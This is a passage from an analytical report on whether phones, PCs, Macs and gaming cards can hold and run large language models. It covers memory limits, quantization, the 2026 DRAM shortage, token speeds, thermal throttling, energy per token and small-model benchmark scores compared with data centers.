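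Counting the main memory of gaming PCs would raise the number of machines that could hold a 32-billion-parameter model. In February 2026, 32 GB was the most common amount among Steam users, according to Wccftech's *Latest Steam Hardware Survey Reveals NVIDIA RTX 5070 Share Grew by 228%*. If 40 percent of the 100 million gaming PCs have at least that much, another 40 million machines could hold the model, though most would run it slowly because the weights would not fit in the graphics card's memory.

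No device in the table can hold a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits. The 512 GB Mac Studio comes closest, but the 500 GB of weights would leave 12 GB for macOS, the cache and everything else. According to TechRadar, Apple's machine-learning team says even the smaller Muse Spark Open, at 493 GB, cannot fit on one machine.

### Storing fewer bits

The simplest way to fit a larger model is to cut the number of bits per weight again. At 3 bits, a 32-billion-parameter model takes 12 GB and fits alongside a modest cache on a 16 GB gaming card. A trillion-parameter model takes 375 GB, which a single 512 GB Mac can hold. At 2 bits, the two models take 8 GB and 250 GB respectively.

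Each additional bit removed reduces quality more than the last. A 4-bit weight can take 16 values and a 2-bit weight only four, so rounding errors grow quickly. In *The case for 4-bit Precision* (2023), Dettmers and Zettlemoyer compared models with 19 million to 176 billion parameters and found that 4 bits almost always gave the best accuracy for a given amount of memory. A smaller model stored at 4 bits was usually more accurate than a larger one stored at 3 bits in the same amount of memory.

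That result is three years old and applies to models that developers compressed after training. Developers can also train a model to tolerate low precision, which reduces the loss in quality. A 2-bit version of a huge model may still beat a small 4-bit model on some tasks, but it won't necessarily match the original's scores.

### Using only part of the model

A mixture-of-experts model reduces how much data the processor reads for each token, but not how much the device must store. Muse Spark Open, for example, uses 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters for each token, so at 4.8 bits per weight the processor reads about 25 GB per token instead of 493 GB. The device still has to store all the experts (the parts the model switches between) because the next token may use a different set, and a long text will probably use nearly all of them.

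Meta runs the model on two connected Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory each, which cost $22,299 apiece, or about $44,600 for the pair. Meta says it tested the model on a range of agent tasks running entirely on the device, including bug fixes and new features for a real iPhone app. Its setup guide also allows four Macs with 256 GB each, which TechRadar notes is cheaper.

### Reading weights from storage

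Phones and computers have far more flash storage, where they keep photos, apps and files, than memory. Even a phone with 128 GB of flash has room for a 32-billion-parameter model. But the fastest common phone storage delivers roughly 4 GB per second, compared with 58 GB per second from the memory of the Xiaomi 15. If a phone had to read all 16 GB of a model's weights from flash for every token, each token would take about 4 seconds.

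*LLM in a Flash* (2023), a paper from Apple, describes a way to fetch much less from flash. It uses models in which most of the intermediate values are exactly zero. A weight that multiplies a zero has no effect, so the processor can skip it. A small extra network predicts which values will be nonzero, and the program loads only the weights for those. The program keeps the weights from the last few tokens in memory, because the next token tends to need many of the same ones. It also stores weights that are used together next to each other, since flash reads one large block faster than many small ones.

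With these methods, the team ran models up to twice as large as the available memory. The models ran 4 to 5 times faster on a CPU and 20 to 25 times faster on a GPU than with simple loading from flash.

*PowerInfer-2* (2024), from researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, extended the idea to phones. The system ran a mixture-of-experts model with 47 billion parameters on a phone at about 11 tokens per second. That model is far larger than the 4-billion-parameter one in the dentist example, but the phone had 24 GB of memory, about three times the average for new phones. The model had also been given extra training to produce more zeros. Many popular models produce few exact zeros, so a phone owner cannot download one and expect the same result.

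Mixture-of-experts models can avoid that requirement because they select which weights to use. Tsai quotes the journalist Federico Viticci as saying that Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model, runs at about 17 tokens per second on a Mac mini with 16 GB of memory. At 4 bits each, the model's weights take 17.5 GB, more than the machine's memory. The setup uses memory mapping, in which the operating system loads pieces of a file as a program accesses them.

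The model uses about 3 billion parameters per token, or 1.5 GB at 4 bits. At 17 tokens per second, the Mac would need to read 26 GB every second, several times what its storage can deliver, so most of those reads must have come from weights already in memory (own arithmetic). Reading weights from flash works when a model is slightly too big for memory, so it might let a 16 GB computer run a 35-billion-parameter model. It will not let a phone run Kimi K2.6 at a useful speed, because that model is many times too big for the phone's memory.

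### The memory shortage of 2026

Memory has become scarce and expensive, which makes it harder to put more in each device. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make about 90 percent of the world's DRAM, the memory chips used in phones, PCs and servers, according to *AI Could Wipe Out Budget Smartphones In 2027* (Sohail, 2026). A factory can use the same silicon wafers to make memory for phones or for AI chips, and data center builders pay more. They also buy in enormous volumes and sign contracts for several years, according to GlobalData research reported in *RAMageddon puts pressure on smartphone prices* (Gibson, 2026), so phone makers compete for the remaining supply.

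One rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips has 20.7 TB of memory, about the same as 1,700 phones with 12 GB each. But AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which Micron has told investors takes about three times as much wafer per gigabyte as ordinary memory. At that ratio, the memory in one rack takes as much wafer as the memory in roughly 5,000 phones (own arithmetic).

Memory prices have risen sharply because supply has grown so little. In the third quarter of 2026, DRAM revenue was 369 percent higher than a year earlier while shipments rose only about 4 percent, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, which cites Counterpoint. This implies that the average price per unit rose to about 4.5 times its level a year earlier. Part of that increase comes from a shift to costlier types of memory, but device makers face similar increases. IDC's *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in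 2026* (2026) puts the rise in memory costs at more than 300 percent in a year.

The rise in memory costs has affected cheap phones most. In the first quarter of 2026, memory made up 59 percent of the component cost of phones under $400, up from 32 percent two quarters earlier, according to Omdia figures in *Thanks, AI companies* (Rao, 2026). For phones under $100, it was 64 percent. Omdia's *Global smartphones priced below $400 will decline by 22%* explains that makers of cheap phones can save little on other parts, such as screens and sensors, because those were already about as cheap as possible.

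Forecasts for the whole phone market worsened during 2026. In May, Omdia expected shipments to fall by 12 percent that year. IDC forecast a 13.9 percent fall, then revised it to 16.7 percent in August. Third-quarter shipments were 20 percent lower than a year earlier, making it the weakest third quarter since 2012, according to Counterpoint estimates in *Memory chip costs drive smartphone shipments to 14-year low* (Rojas, 2026). In November, *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%* (Wang, 2026) reported a similar full-year fall in shipments of the main chips in phones.

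Makers are also putting less memory in some of the phones they still sell. Gibson reports that Google cut the base memory of its Pixel 11 Pro models from 16 GB to 12 GB while raising their prices. Under the assumptions above, that cut reduces the amount of text that fits in memory alongside a 4-billion-parameter model from about 37,000 tokens to 24,000. In February, IDC (2026) had predicted that some 12 GB phones would be replaced by 8 GB phones at the same price, and that basic PCs would also come with less memory.

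The damage to AI capacity, though, is smaller than the fall in phone sales suggests. IDC's forecasts of $613 billion in sales and an average price of $581 imply about 1.06 billion phones in 2026, some 210 million fewer than in 2025 (own arithmetic). Most of the lost sales are of cheap phones that could hardly have held a 4-billion-parameter model. Omdia expects shipments of phones above $400 to grow by 5.7 percent, and says makers are still adding memory to premium phones while freezing or cutting it in cheaper ones. The average memory per phone sold could therefore keep rising even as the market shrinks.

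Demand for high-memory computers is even stronger. Pandey (2026) reports in *Blame AI companies for Mac mini and Mac Studio shortage* that OpenAI and Anthropic have been buying so many Macs for AI agents that the machines have become hard to find. This is good evidence of demand but weaker evidence that more capable models are running locally, because an agent can work on a Mac while its model runs in a data center. Macs bought by AI companies also don't add to the hardware in people's homes.

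High prices will keep that demand from spreading to tens of millions of households. In March 2025, a Mac Studio with 512 GB cost $9,499. Apple withdrew that option a year later, when the shortage hit, and had withdrawn the 256 GB option by May 2026. The 512 GB version that returned in November costs $22,299, and each gigabyte of the upgrade costs 3.9 times as much as before, according to TechRadar.

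### When memory might get cheaper

Early relief now looks less likely. In June, Omdia expected the fall in phone shipments to slow to 0.9 percent in 2027, according to Apple Must's *Omdia says the hammer has fallen on low-cost smartphones*. By December, phone makers were planning for a much larger fall. *Smartphone makers cut 2027 shipment targets as memory tightens* (Jie, 2026) lists targets from supply-chain sources for eight large makers, including cuts of 29 percent at Vivo and 25 percent at Xiaomi. The eight targets total about 810 million phones, 13 percent fewer than in 2026 (own arithmetic). The companies have not confirmed the figures.

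New factories take years to build. In August, IDC forecast that prices would keep rising until at least 2028, when it expects supply to stabilize. Samsung expects supply to stay tight through 2028, and Micron does not expect its first New York factory to start production before 2030, according to GlobalData's October research. Much of the new capacity will serve AI data centers. Chinese memory makers could supply some phone companies sooner, but Sohail cites the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo, who thinks a deal between Apple and one of these makers would reduce the risk of running short without lowering prices.

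Many of the phones in use in 2030 will be models from 2026 to 2028, when makers have strong reasons to keep memory at 8 or 12 GB. A sharp fall in memory prices in 2029 would improve the newest phones first and leave most others unchanged.

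## How fast do these devices run a model, and for how long?

Once a model fits in memory, bandwidth sets a ceiling on how fast it can write, because each token requires another reading of the weights and the key-value cache:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ (bytes of weights read per token + bytes of key-value cache)

A model with about 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each has 4 GB of weights. With a short prompt, a phone that reads 55 GB per second can run this model at no more than 55 ÷ 4, or about 14, tokens per second.

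The table does the same division for other hardware, assuming one user and a negligible cache. The bandwidth figures for the M4 and M5 laptop chips come from Apple, and those for Nvidia's H100 and H200 come from *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026). The speeds are this report's own calculations.

| | Bandwidth (GB per second) | 4 billion parameters (2 GB) | 8 billion (4 GB) | 32 billion (16 GB) |
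|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship phone | 55 | 28 | 14 | does not fit |
| Laptop with Apple M4 | 120 | 60 | 30 | 8 |
| Laptop with Apple M5 | 153 | 77 | 38 | 10 |
| Gaming card (RTX 4060) | 272 | 136 | 68 | does not fit |
| Nvidia H100 | 3,350 | 1,675 | 838 | 209 |
| Nvidia H200 | 4,800 | 2,400 | 1,200 | 300 |

Good software gets close to these ceilings. Cai and colleagues measured 13.2 tokens per second on the CPU of a Xiaomi 15 running Qwen2.5-7B, whose weights take about 4 GB at 4 bits.

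Longer texts lower the maximum speed because the cache grows. An 11,400-token prompt produces a 1.7 GB cache, which lowers Qwen3-4B's maximum speed from 28 tokens per second to 15 at a memory bandwidth of 55 GB per second (own arithmetic).

To reach the 35 tokens per second that Epoch AI assumes users expect, a phone could read at most 1.6 GB per token, or about 3 billion parameters at 4 bits each. At 8 tokens per second, the slower standard of human thought, it could read nearly 14 billion parameters per token. Almost no phone can hold that many, so at this rate memory capacity limits model size before speed does.

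About 45 million devices have enough memory to run a 32-billion-parameter model on a long task, and most of them are PCs with NPUs. At the assumed memory bandwidth of 90 GB per second, such a PC could generate fewer than 6 tokens per second. A gaming card with 24 GB of memory, such as the RTX 4090, reads about 1,000 GB per second and could generate about 60 tokens per second, but only around 3 million of these cards are in use.

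Mixture-of-experts models suit these PCs much better. If a model has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion per token, the same PC reads just 1.5 GB for each token and could write up to 60 tokens per second. Apple ran one such model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on laptops with 24 GB of memory, where it took up 17.3 GB.

### Why more TOPS do not raise the ceiling

TOPS does not appear in the formula, because a faster NPU would only wait longer for the weights.

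Apple's comparison of its M4 and M5 laptops is close to a controlled test of faster arithmetic, because the M5 added matrix-multiplication circuits to the GPU while memory bandwidth rose by only 28 percent. With prompts of 4,096 tokens, the M5 produced its first token 3.3 to 4.1 times as fast as the M4, because processing the prompt (prefill) depends on arithmetic. It generated later tokens only 19 to 27 percent faster, in line with the increase in bandwidth.

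*LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tested a device with even more computing power relative to its memory bandwidth, a Raspberry Pi 5 computer with a Hailo-10H NPU rated at 40 TOPS. It generated 6.9 tokens per second with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. The paper attributes this speed to the bandwidth of the NPU's own memory, and the manufacturer reports almost the same speed.

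Speculative decoding uses some of the idle arithmetic capacity. A small model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single reading of its weights. Each correct prediction saves one reading. The gain depends on how predictable the text is, and the phone needs enough memory for both models.

### Batching

Batching lets a chip use each reading of the model's weights to produce tokens for many users. An H100 needs 1.2 milliseconds to read 4 GB of weights. One token takes about 16 billion operations, which the chip can do in 0.008 milliseconds at full 8-bit speed, so it could do the arithmetic for about 150 tokens during one reading (own arithmetic). If 150 people are waiting for answers, the operator can serve each of them nearly as fast as it could serve one person alone.

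The real gain is smaller because users share the weights but not the key-value caches, so the chip has to read each user's cache separately. In MLPerf, an industry speed test, the cloud company Lambda used a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips to summarize news articles with Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The server generated 160,403 tokens per second, or about 20,000 per chip. A B200 reads roughly 8,000 GB per second, so with 4 GB of weights it could generate at most 2,000 tokens per second for a single user, which means batching raised its output at least tenfold.

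One B200 has about as much bandwidth as 145 phones, but it writes tokens about as fast as 1,400 phones when running a model of this size (own arithmetic). Lambda's server still wrote 128,750 tokens per second in the version of the test that requires quick responses, a fifth less than in the version that doesn't.

Data centers keep much of this advantage with models far too large for a phone. StorageReview reports that 288 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips generated 2.49 million tokens per second with DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Each chip generated about 8,700 tokens per second, as many as 620 phones running a model 80 times smaller. Nvidia had listed a record of 5,842 per chip in the previous round of MLPerf, so output per chip rose by nearly half within one generation of chips.

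DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its parameters for each token, which helps data centers as much as it helps laptops. Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, and NVIDIA's record for it was only 224 tokens per second per chip.

Counting tokens instead of bandwidth changes the comparison between devices and data centers. The next table assumes that every device runs a model with 4 GB of weights at its speed ceiling, for one user. It leaves out the 3 billion slower phones, which have too little memory. For data centers, it uses Lambda's result and counts a B200 as 2.3 H100-equivalents. This gives about 8,800 tokens per second for each of the 42 million H100-equivalents sold by the third quarter of 2026. All the token totals are this report's own calculations.

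| | Bandwidth (million TB per second) | Tokens per second (billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast phones | 87 | 22 |
| PCs with NPUs | 12 | 3 |
| Gaming cards | 27 | 7 |
| Macs with Apple chips | 10 | 2.5 |
| Teslas | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| **All of these devices** | **137** | **34** |
| **AI chips in data centers** | **150–200** | **370** |

The devices have most of the data centers' bandwidth but could generate only about 9 percent as many tokens. The data-center total is probably too high, because Lambda tuned its server for the test, the articles were short and older chips gain less from batching. Even at half that total, data centers would generate more than five times as many tokens as the devices. The device total is probably too high as well, because it assumes that every fast phone can spare 4 GB for weights and that all the devices run at once.

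Devices can also batch requests if their owners have enough of them. With Qwen2.5-7B, the Xiaomi 15's NPU read prompts at 1,021 tokens per second but wrote only 13.6, so it had plenty of unused computing capacity while writing. A gaming card has even more. Someone who runs ten agents at once on a gaming PC could get several times the output in the table, as long as the card has enough memory for ten caches. Few phones have that many requests waiting or enough free memory to batch them.

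### Does the NPU or the CPU write faster?

The table uses the bandwidth of the Xiaomi 15's CPU and GPU. The NPU's bandwidth is 39.7 GB per second, which would limit a model with 4 GB of weights to 10 tokens per second. But Cai and colleagues measured 13.6 tokens per second on the NPU with Qwen2.5-7B, which requires about 50 GB per second (own arithmetic).

The likely explanation is that the NPU has another route to memory. It can copy weights in large blocks into a small, fast memory on the chip, at up to 74 GB per second, while it works on the previous block. Qualcomm's own software presumably does this, though it takes careful programming. The software also rounded the model's intermediate values, and the model did about 20 percent worse on a standard measure of text prediction than on the CPU.

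Three studies from 2026 reached different conclusions about which processor to use:

| | Phone chips | Software | Faster in prefill | Faster in decode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Qualcomm, 2023 to 2025 | Five programs, including llama.cpp and Qualcomm's | NPU, with suitable software | Usually the CPU |
| *When NPUs Are Not Always Faster* | Qualcomm, 2023 | llama.cpp on both | CPU, by up to 1.6 times | NPU, by 1.05 to 1.2 times |
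| *How Far Are We From On-Device VLM Inference?* | Qualcomm, 2024 | Alibaba's MNN on the CPU, Qualcomm's GenieX on the NPU | Mostly compared the NPU with the GPU | Depends on the model |

Software explains the disagreement about prefill. One of the phones that Cai and colleagues tested, the Xiaomi 14, has the same chip as the phone in *When NPUs Are Not Always Faster*. Running Llama 3.2 3B on it with llama.cpp, Cai and colleagues also found the CPU faster, at 59 tokens per second against 15 for the NPU. With MNN, which hands the work to Qualcomm's code, the same NPU processed 440 tokens per second. Llama.cpp had left the NPU's matrix circuits idle, as described earlier.

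The disagreement about decode is harder to explain. Both studies ran the same model on the same chip with llama.cpp, but Cai and colleagues measured 17.1 tokens per second on the CPU and 3.9 on the NPU, while *When NPUs Are Not Always Faster* found the NPU 14 percent faster. The studies used different versions of llama.cpp. Cai and colleagues also restricted it to three CPU cores and used 256-token prompts, while the other team ran six threads and used prompts of about 1,281 tokens. Any of these differences could contribute to the disagreement, but neither study tests them separately.

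A fixed delay on the NPU also slows small models. The CPU has to start each operation on the NPU and wait for the result, a round trip of 20 to 30 microseconds. Cai and colleagues counted about 533 operations per token, so the round trips alone can take more than 10 milliseconds per token. This delay matters more for a model with 1 billion parameters than for a large model, which spends far longer reading its weights.

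*How Far Are We From On-Device VLM Inference?* shows why some models run faster on a phone's CPU and others on its NPU. On a OnePlus 13T with 4,096 tokens of context, SmolVLM2-500M generated 60.5 tokens per second on the CPU and 39.9 on the NPU. Gemma 4 E2B was faster on the NPU, at 24.3 tokens per second compared with 10.4 on the CPU. SmolVLM2's feed-forward layers, which hold most of a typical model's weights, took almost the same time on both processors, and the gap came from its attention layers. Gemma's attention layers work with wide blocks of numbers that suit the NPU's matrix circuits, whereas GenieX sends SmolVLM2's narrower blocks to slower circuits.

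The choice of processor matters less for the world total than these disputes suggest, because the CPU, GPU and NPU share one main memory. A better choice brings a phone closer to the speed limit set by that memory but doesn't raise the limit much.

### What heat does to speed

Cai and colleagues tested phones under favorable conditions. They cooled each phone's battery below 28°C before a test, turned off the screen and kept the workloads short, and no phone slowed down from heat. In normal use, a phone can get too hot because it has no fan and loses heat only through its case. It then slows its processors, which is called throttling.

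Tummalapalli and colleagues tested how phones handle repeated requests by asking each device for the same long essay 20 times, with a one-second pause in between. Every device ran Qwen2.5-1.5B at 4 bits. An iPhone 16 Pro peaked at 40.5 tokens per second. By the third essay it had become warm, and from then until the sixteenth it averaged 25.0 tokens per second, 38 percent below its peak. It settled at 23.7 for the last four. At those speeds, the phone slowed down after less than a minute of work (own arithmetic).

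A Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra had a lower peak speed but slowed less, from 12.2 tokens per second to about 10.4, a drop of 15 percent. To keep the phone cool, the researchers had turned off its screen and made it process prompts in small pieces. In earlier runs without these measures, the phone had cut its GPU to the lowest speed.

The S24 Ultra's low speed is due more to software than to heat. The phone has the same chip as the Xiaomi 14, on which Cai and colleagues ran the same model at 45.7 tokens per second using MNN on the CPU. The Xiaomi reached only 16.8 using MLC-LLM, the program Tummalapalli and colleagues used, on the GPU. With better software, the S24 Ultra could probably generate well over 10 tokens per second for a while, though it might then throttle more.

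A phone can become too hot to hold comfortably, and have to slow down or stop, before its processors are in danger. *EnerInfer* (Zou, Liu et al., 2026) sets the limit for the back of a phone at 42°C. A high-end phone decoding steadily at full speed passed that limit within 100 seconds. When it started at 37°C, warm from earlier use, it reached 42°C in 40 seconds and generated 690 tokens in that time. At a slower, more efficient setting, it lasted 165 seconds and generated 1,784 tokens.

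Agents that process screenshots heat a phone faster, because images take a lot of arithmetic to process. In *How Far Are We From On-Device VLM Inference?*, a OnePlus 13T used a 2-billion-parameter model to navigate the Wi-Fi settings. The five steps took 146 seconds in total, and the slowest took 37 seconds. The NPU reached 107°C, and the phone's estimated surface temperature reached 69°C, which is too hot to hold. The phone processed images and prompts more slowly as it heated up.

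Devices can slow down more during longer runs. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) describes training a model on an iOS phone, which is heavier work than running one. The phone started at 166 tokens per second and settled at 83 to 89. Half of that drop happened in about six minutes, but the speed took more than half an hour to settle. After training stopped, the phone recovered almost all its speed within six minutes.

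That quick recovery suits an assistant that answers a few questions an hour, but it helps little with continuous work, because a phone generates no text while it cools. For an agent that works without a break, the relevant figure is the settled speed.

Laptops and desktops have fans and hold their speed much better. Tummalapalli and colleagues repeated the 20-essay test on a laptop with an Nvidia RTX 4050 graphics card. It averaged 131.7 tokens per second, with little variation and no throttling, even though running on battery limited the card to less than half its rated power.

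If all fast phones lost 40 percent of their speed, as the iPhone did, their combined speed would fall from 22 billion to 13 billion tokens per second. The total for all devices would fall from 34 billion to about 25 billion, which is 7 percent of the data centers' output (own arithmetic).

### Energy and battery life

The energy a phone uses heats it and drains its battery. The table below compares energy per token. The phone and laptop figures are from Cai and colleagues and from Tummalapalli and colleagues, and the single-request figures for data-center chips are from *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*. The last row is this report's own calculation, which divides an assumed 14 kilowatts for a server with eight B200 chips by the speed Lambda reported.

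| Hardware | Model | What the figure covers | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| OnePlus 15, CPU | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Main chip | 0.10 |
| Galaxy S24 Ultra, GPU | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Whole phone, screen off | 0.14 |
| Laptop with RTX 4050 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Graphics card | 0.30 |
| OnePlus 15, CPU | Llama 3.2 3B | Main chip | 0.21 |
| H200, one request at a time | Llama 3.2 3B | GPU | 4.1 |
| H100, one request at a time | Llama 3.2 3B | GPU | 6.7 |
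| OnePlus 15, CPU | Qwen2.5-7B | Main chip | 0.44 |
| Eight B200s, batched | Llama 3.1 8B | Whole server | 0.09 |

These figures are only roughly comparable, because the researchers measured different parts of each machine. The Galaxy's figure also leaves out the unusually long 91 seconds it spent processing the prompt for each essay. Including that time would raise its energy use to about 0.37 joules per token (own arithmetic). The H100 and H200 gave short answers, so processing the prompt accounts for a large share of the energy in their figures.

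Still, the differences are large enough to show that batching reduces the energy a server uses per token. With one request at a time, an H100 used about 30 times as much energy per token as the phone did with the same 3-billion-parameter model. A fully loaded server handling many requests at once uses about a fifth as much as the phone does with a model of similar size. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) also reports that energy per token fell on B200 chips as the number of simultaneous requests rose.

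Laptops are also less efficient than data-center chips. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) compared an Apple M4 Max with a B200 on the same models and found that the B200 delivered 1.6 to 2.3 times as much "intelligence per joule", a measure of how well a model performs for the energy it uses. Most of the 90 percent power saving that Access Partnership claims for devices would therefore have to come from using smaller models.

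Sending a request to a data center can also save the phone's battery. Zou and colleagues found that a phone polishing a piece of text drew at least 1.38 times as much power when it ran the model itself as when it used the cloud.

Phones could use less energy with different settings, because by default they run at high speed while a model is generating text. Cai and colleagues lowered the clock speed of a phone's CPU, which cut its energy per token by about half and its decode speed by only 13 percent. Zou and colleagues got 50 to 65 percent more tokens per joule from the NPU and memory of their high-end phone at a target of 5 tokens per second. Over a whole task, though, the phones and laptop they tested saved only 4 to 11 percent of their energy, because the screen and other parts kept drawing power.

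The iPhone used 5 percent of its battery to write the 20 essays, which took about 11 minutes. At that rate, a full charge would last less than four hours and produce about 330,000 tokens. A larger model drains a battery faster. At 0.44 joules per token, a phone with a 19-watt-hour battery could write about 155,000 tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model, even if nothing else used power (own arithmetic). GPT-5 needs 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do an hour's worth of human programming. Generating that many tokens on the phone with the 7-billion-parameter model would take between two thirds of a charge and more than six charges.

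The laptop lasted an even shorter time. In Tummalapalli and colleagues' test, writing 20 essays took it under six minutes and used 12 percent of its battery. At that rate, a full charge would last about 45 minutes (own arithmetic), although they estimate two to three hours.

A charger solves the battery problem for a few cents a day in most countries, since a phone that draws 5 watts around the clock uses 0.12 kilowatt-hours. Heat can still slow the phone, as in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, where the phone lost half its speed while plugged in.

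## How capable are the models that fit?

A good laptop can hold a model that answers most everyday questions about as well as a model several times its size. Small models do much worse at tasks that take many steps, and models that fit on a phone fail most such tasks.

### Answering single questions

In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested more than 20 open-weight models on about a million queries. Roughly half were prompts people had sent to ChatGPT. The rest were mostly reasoning questions in subjects such as mathematics and physics, plus 38,500 exam-style questions. On the reasoning and exam questions, a model had to give the correct answer. On the ChatGPT prompts, another model compared the tested model's reply with one from Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model with 235 billion parameters, and a win or a tie counted as a success.

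| Model | Parameters | Queries answered successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 69.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 71.3% |

Going from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters raised the success rate by 20 points, but going from 32 billion to 120 billion added only 2. At least among these models, having more than about 20 GB of memory made little difference on single questions.

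The paper's headline figure of 88.7 percent is higher because it counts a query as answered if any of the models got it right, but a user doesn't know in advance which model to ask. Lucky guesses can also raise the score when this many models are pooled. MMLU-Pro, one of the exam sets, has ten possible answers per question, so at least one of 20 models guessing at random would be right 88 percent of the time (own arithmetic). That set made up only about 1 percent of the queries, so guessing cannot explain the headline figure. Still, the 71.3 percent for the best single model is a better guide to what one device can do.

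The main text and an appendix table also give different figures, 88.3 percent and 63.0 percent, for what appears to be the same measure on reasoning questions. Using the lower figure would reduce the total to about 81 percent (own arithmetic).

According to the paper, the best local model answered 23.2 percent of queries in 2023, 48.7 percent in 2024 and 71.3 percent in 2025. Part of that growth comes from larger models. The best model in 2024 was Llama 3.1 8B, and the best in 2025 was GPT-OSS-120B, running on a Mac with 128 GB of memory. The gain from 2024 to 2025 was about 23 points, but only about 9 points between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, which both have 8 billion parameters.

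Phones do worse than the table suggests. On an iPhone 16 Pro, Qwen3-4B at 4 bits answered 38.0 percent of a smaller set of queries, compared with 44.5 percent on a desktop Mac. Each query took 37 seconds on the phone, compared with 3.5 seconds on the Mac. The paper attributes the lower accuracy to how the phone's software compresses weights and to the shortage of memory for the key-value cache.

### Tasks with many steps

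Small error rates add up over a long task. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time and never recovers from a mistake completes a 20-step task 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, that rises to 82 percent (own arithmetic). Real agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes, but single-question tests don't measure that ability or how errors add up.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also ran a small agent test. GPT-OSS-120B, which had answered 71.3 percent of single queries, completed only 28.2 percent of 80 tasks that required using a computer's command line. The best model they ran on the Mac, MiniMax-M2.5, completed 37.5 percent. On GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require tools, MiniMax-M2.5 scored 14.2 percent and Qwen3-30B scored 6.4 percent.

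The same models scored only about 2 points higher on a server with eight H100 chips, so the Mac had little effect on their scores. The GAIA scores are hard to trust, though. The paper calls the experiment a sanity check, and on the server the large Qwen3-235B did worse than Qwen3-30B, which suggests that the agent software worked poorly with some models.

For phones, the best evidence comes from Dong and Jiang, whose agent picks from a short list of labelled actions. They tested it on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in Android apps. The agent and its model ran on a Xiaomi 17, while a PC simulated the Android device that the agent operated. In the table, "conventional" means an agent that writes out its reasoning and action in free text.

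| Agent | Easy tasks completed | Medium and hard tasks completed | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, reads screen text | 13.1% | 5.5% | 34.8 |
| Conventional, sees screenshots only | 14.8% | 7.3% | 16.1 |
| Dong and Jiang's, reads screen text | 37.7% | 7.3% | 5.2 |
| Dong and Jiang's, text and screenshots | 31.1% | 5.5% | 37.5 |

All four agents used Qwen models with 4 billion parameters and the same software, llama.cpp. The best result corresponds to 23 of 61 easy tasks and 4 of 55 harder ones, or 23 percent overall (own arithmetic). The new design nearly tripled the conventional text agent's success rate on easy tasks, but completed only four of the harder tasks instead of three. Dong and Jiang conclude that the model's limited reasoning and planning hold the agent back on the harder tasks.

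This small model did worse when it reasoned at length before acting, though larger models often do better. When Dong and Jiang let it reason freely about uncertain decisions, its success rate on easy tasks fell from 37.7 to 21.3 percent, and the time per step rose from 4.4 to 24.1 seconds.

The same agent did worse with Qualcomm's own software, completing only 23.0 percent of easy tasks and 3.6 percent of the others. That software also rounds the model's intermediate values, which may explain the drop, but the experiment changed several things at once.

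These results probably understate what a phone could do at the end of 2026. The text model dates from mid-2025, and Dong and Jiang gave it no special training for operating apps. The study left out agents that depend on cloud models, so it does not measure how far phones trail data centers.

### The strongest models of late 2026

One of the strongest models for laptops and gaming cards is Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, which has 27 billion parameters. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, noted that it had the same score as GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed OpenAI model. It scored one point below GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, open-weight models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters.

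The index's current version combines ten evaluations, which test office work and automation as well as question answering, according to Artificial Analysis' *小規模オープンウェイトAIモデルの比較(4B~40B)*, the Japanese edition of the firm's page on small models. The firm has changed the index's scale since August, so the score of 52 is not comparable with scores from November. GPT-5.6 Luna was also no longer among the best closed models by November.

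Qwen3.8 27B is still among the top small models. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* ranks it and Nanbeige4.3-33B highest on a newer measure, the Progress Index. A possible rival is Inkling 2 Mini, a 26-billion-parameter model that Thinking Machines Lab released on November 20. *Thinking Machines Ships Inkling 2 Mini* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it runs on a Mac with 32 GB of memory and beats Qwen3.8 27B on coding tests, according to the company. The model runs text through some of its layers more than once, which adds computation without adding weights to store. This suits devices with spare computing power but little memory.

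Edge0 (2026) claims that its open-source model with 145 billion parameters runs on a laptop with a peak memory use of 29 GB, writes more than 80 tokens per second and competes with specific cloud models in coding and reasoning. At 4 bits each, 145 billion weights would take about 73 GB (own arithmetic), so the model must store its weights in far fewer bits, keep many of them on the laptop's drive, or both. The quality claims are the company's own, and it chose the cloud models for comparison.

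High-memory workstations can hold models with 40 to 150 billion parameters. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Medium Open Source AI Models (40B-150B)* ranks Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and InclusionAI's Ling-3.0-flash-VL highest in that class. GLM-5.2 needs a more expensive machine. Osman (2026) reports in *The Desktop Frontier* that it can run on a DGX Station, an Nvidia computer that fits under a desk, or on a server with eight professional graphics cards. Some open-weight models are too large even for those machines. Willison lists Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take 1,400 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter (own arithmetic).

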